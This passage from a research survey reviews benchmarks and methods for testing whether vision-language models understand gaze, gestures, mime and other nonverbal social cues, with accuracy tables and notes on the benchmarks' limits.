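where precision and recall compare the people the model names with those who took part in the event. If the event involves two people, naming exactly those two earns 2. Naming only one of them earns 1.5, and listing all four people in the room earns 1. The model therefore can't earn the full reward by mentioning everyone.

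Qwen3.5-9B scored 8 points higher with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may come from another part of the method, which rewards the model for setting out its gaze and gesture evidence under separate headings. The same automatic process produced the training and test questions, so the model may also have learned some of that process's errors.

The gains on other tests were much smaller. On MMSI, which asks whom a speaker is addressing and whom a pronoun refers to, the average score of each of the two models Kim and colleagues trained rose by about half a point. On the questions about whom a speaker is addressing, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 67.9% to 71.2%, but Qwen3-VL-8B didn't improve.

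### Whether a transcript is enough

A transcript can reveal a lot about a conversation, so a test of nonverbal understanding also needs to be run with the transcript and no video. Huynh and colleagues did this for NEST and found that the transcript made up for little of the missing video. Without the video, accuracy fell by an average of 32% when models received only the question and by 28% when they also received a transcript. Adding the transcript to the video raised accuracy by only 1%.

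Speech helps more when the adult's words are part of the answer. In a related test, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-27B to describe what a child did and how the caregiver responded in clips from a parent-coaching programme. Adding the audio raised the share of caregivers' responses that the model described correctly from 12.2% to 25.7%, and the share of children's actions from 15.6% to 18.5%.

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, averaging 32 seconds. It tested models on the original clips, on clips with added subtitles, and on clips with all on-screen text removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.7%, 62.4% and 60.2%, respectively. These small differences show that text adds little to the video. As with Video-MME's subtitles, they don't show how many questions a model could answer from a transcript alone.

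SIV-Bench also shows that recognising a social scene is easier for models than interpreting it. On the original clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 85% of the questions about visible things, but 54% of those about emotions, intentions and relationships. On the 200 questions that were hardest for models, people scored 74.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 45.5%. Those questions were chosen because models fail them, so this gap overstates the difference on ordinary clips.

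Mime has no speech. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 86 mimed actions made with motion capture, varying the character, background and viewpoint. The models did significantly worse than people.

### First-person video with eye-tracking

In video from a head-mounted camera, the wearer's eyes are never visible, so the model has to use the hands, the objects and the camera's movement to guess where the wearer is looking. Researchers can record the gaze point with an eye tracker and give it to the model. If this corrects a wrong answer, the model had lacked the information. If the answer is still wrong, the model either can't use the information or has some other difficulty with the question.

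*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment on EgoGazeVQA, which has 1,757 five-option questions on 913 short clips. One question is what the wearer looked at immediately after reading a recipe. The researchers supplied the gaze as coordinates in the prompt, as a red circle on each frame, or as a heat map that builds up over the clip. *StreamGaze* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compares similar methods on longer recordings of cooking, laboratory work and assembly. The table gives accuracy.

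| Benchmark | Model | No gaze | Coordinates | Gaze drawn on frames | Heat map | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoGazeVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 66.3% | 83.8% |
| EgoGazeVQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 51.0% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 57.2% | 83.8% |
| EgoGazeVQA | GPT-4o mini | 57.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.7% | 83.8% |
| EgoGazeVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.7% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
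| StreamGaze | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 82.7% |

Drawing the gaze point did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on either benchmark. It raised the 72-billion-parameter version's score by 3.4 points, and the heat map raised it by 5.8. The heat map's gain is a quarter of the 23-point gap between the model and people, so most of the gap remains even when the model receives the true gaze.

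The StreamGaze results for stronger models also suggest that they fail to use the gaze information they are given. Every model received frames with a green dot at the gaze point, a red circle around it and an explanation of both. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 59.8%. One question asked only which object the wearer was looking at, so the model mainly had to name what was under the dot. On the easier version of this question, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. People scored 96%.

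Sampling probably adds to the errors on questions about the past. The proprietary models received 16 frames. If these are spread evenly over the first ten minutes of a recording, they are 37.5 seconds apart, and a two-second look has about a 5% chance of appearing in one. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.0% on questions about the order in which the wearer looked at things, slightly above the human score of 70.7%. Its frames can't have included most of those looks, so many of the answers could probably be guessed from the options or the logic of the activity.

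Peng and colleagues also tested whether a model could supply the gaze data itself. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to estimate where the wearer was looking, then gave its estimates back to it as a heat map.

| Source of the clips | No gaze | True gaze | The model's own estimate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 60.1% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 0.154 |
| EgoExo4D | 61.7% | 67.3% | 64.5% | 0.038 |
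| EGTEA | 59.3% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 0.119 |

The model's gaze estimates helped only where they were fairly accurate. Overall they added 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 points for the true gaze. The model therefore estimates gaze poorly and gains little even when given the true gaze.

Fine-tuning on about 500 questions from EGTEA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the other two sources from 54.0% to 69.5%, even though the prompt included no gaze data. The researchers conclude that training directs the model's attention to the right objects. But Qwen2.5-VL wrote the benchmark's questions and options, so the 7B model may have learned how correct options tend to be worded. Testing the model without the video would show how much of the gain comes from wording.

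### Giving a model other people's gaze

When the camera films other people, no eye tracker supplies their gaze, but a specialised model can estimate it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GazeCoT*, a project at Tsinghua University, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A face detector finds each person.
2. A new version of Gaze-LLE, with the DINOv3 encoder, estimates each person's gaze target.
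3. Software draws a box around the face, a line to the target and a dot on it. A smaller language model describes a close-up of the area around the dot.
4. The main language model receives the original image, the marked images and the descriptions, and reasons about the question.

On the first-round table photographs by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 44.0% without a gaze estimate, barely above guessing, and 68.4% with one. With estimates from the older Gaze-LLE, it scored 54.4%. Four language models all reached nearly 70%, which suggests that the gaze estimate limits accuracy. People averaged 91%. An estimator that follows the head instead of the eyes will pass that bias on to the language model.

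On 320 new questions about social situations, such as what a girl is about to pick up, the gain was smaller, around 10 points. The researchers wrote many of the questions from gaze labels, so the set favours cases where gaze matters.

These gains are larger than those for first-person video, probably in large part because the questions differ. In the table photographs, the line points at the answer. To answer a question about someone's intentions, the model must also work out what the look means. Models therefore seem to fail in simple scenes mainly because they don't see gaze, while failing to use it seems to matter more as the questions become more social. The studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

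Ye and colleagues also tried the system on 11 video clips of parents and children playing, each 20 to 60 seconds long. GPT-4.1 wrote notes on each clip from one frame per second and a transcript, with or without the gaze information. Ten graduate students in early childhood education rated the notes without knowing which system had written them. The average accuracy rating was 4.0 out of 7 without the gaze information and 5.4 with it. One rater said the system caught short gaps in joint attention that the rater would sometimes miss. At one frame per second, however, it would miss more than half of all 0.4-second glances.

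### Why most gaze models work frame by frame

Wang and colleagues note in *Eyes on VLM* that studies of specialised gaze models found little or no gain from modelling time across several frames, so most of these models still process each frame separately. A single frame evidently shows, for the most part, where someone is looking at that instant.

The finding is less informative about social signals, because benchmarks that score frame by frame give almost no credit for detecting the moment when someone looks away.

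In practice, a system can run a gaze model on many frames and work out the sequence afterwards. Kim and colleagues did this to label their videos:

1. Software tracks each person, so that a gaze point always belongs to the same individual.
2. A gaze model estimates each person's target in each frame, and software fills short gaps.
3. Software subtracts the position of the face from the gaze point and measures how fast the difference changes. Subtracting the face keeps a person's movement across the picture from counting as a shift of gaze.
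4. It measures how tightly the gaze points of the whole group cluster. The score is 1 when everyone looks at the same spot and falls towards 0 as the points spread out.
5. Rules turn these measurements into events, such as mutual gaze, or one person following another's gaze.

A language model could then receive a list of timed events alongside the transcript. For the half-hour talk, this would remove the sampling problem without filling the input with 9,000 frames, and the model could search for the glance in text instead of images.

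The weak point is false alarms. If the gaze model is wrong in 1% of 9,000 frames, the list could contain up to 90 glances that never happened. Smoothing over neighbouring frames would remove many of them, but at five frames per second a 0.4-second glance lasts only two frames, so smoothing could remove real glances too. StreamGaze avoids this problem by keeping only looks that last at least two seconds, so a high score on it wouldn't show that a model can detect such short glances.
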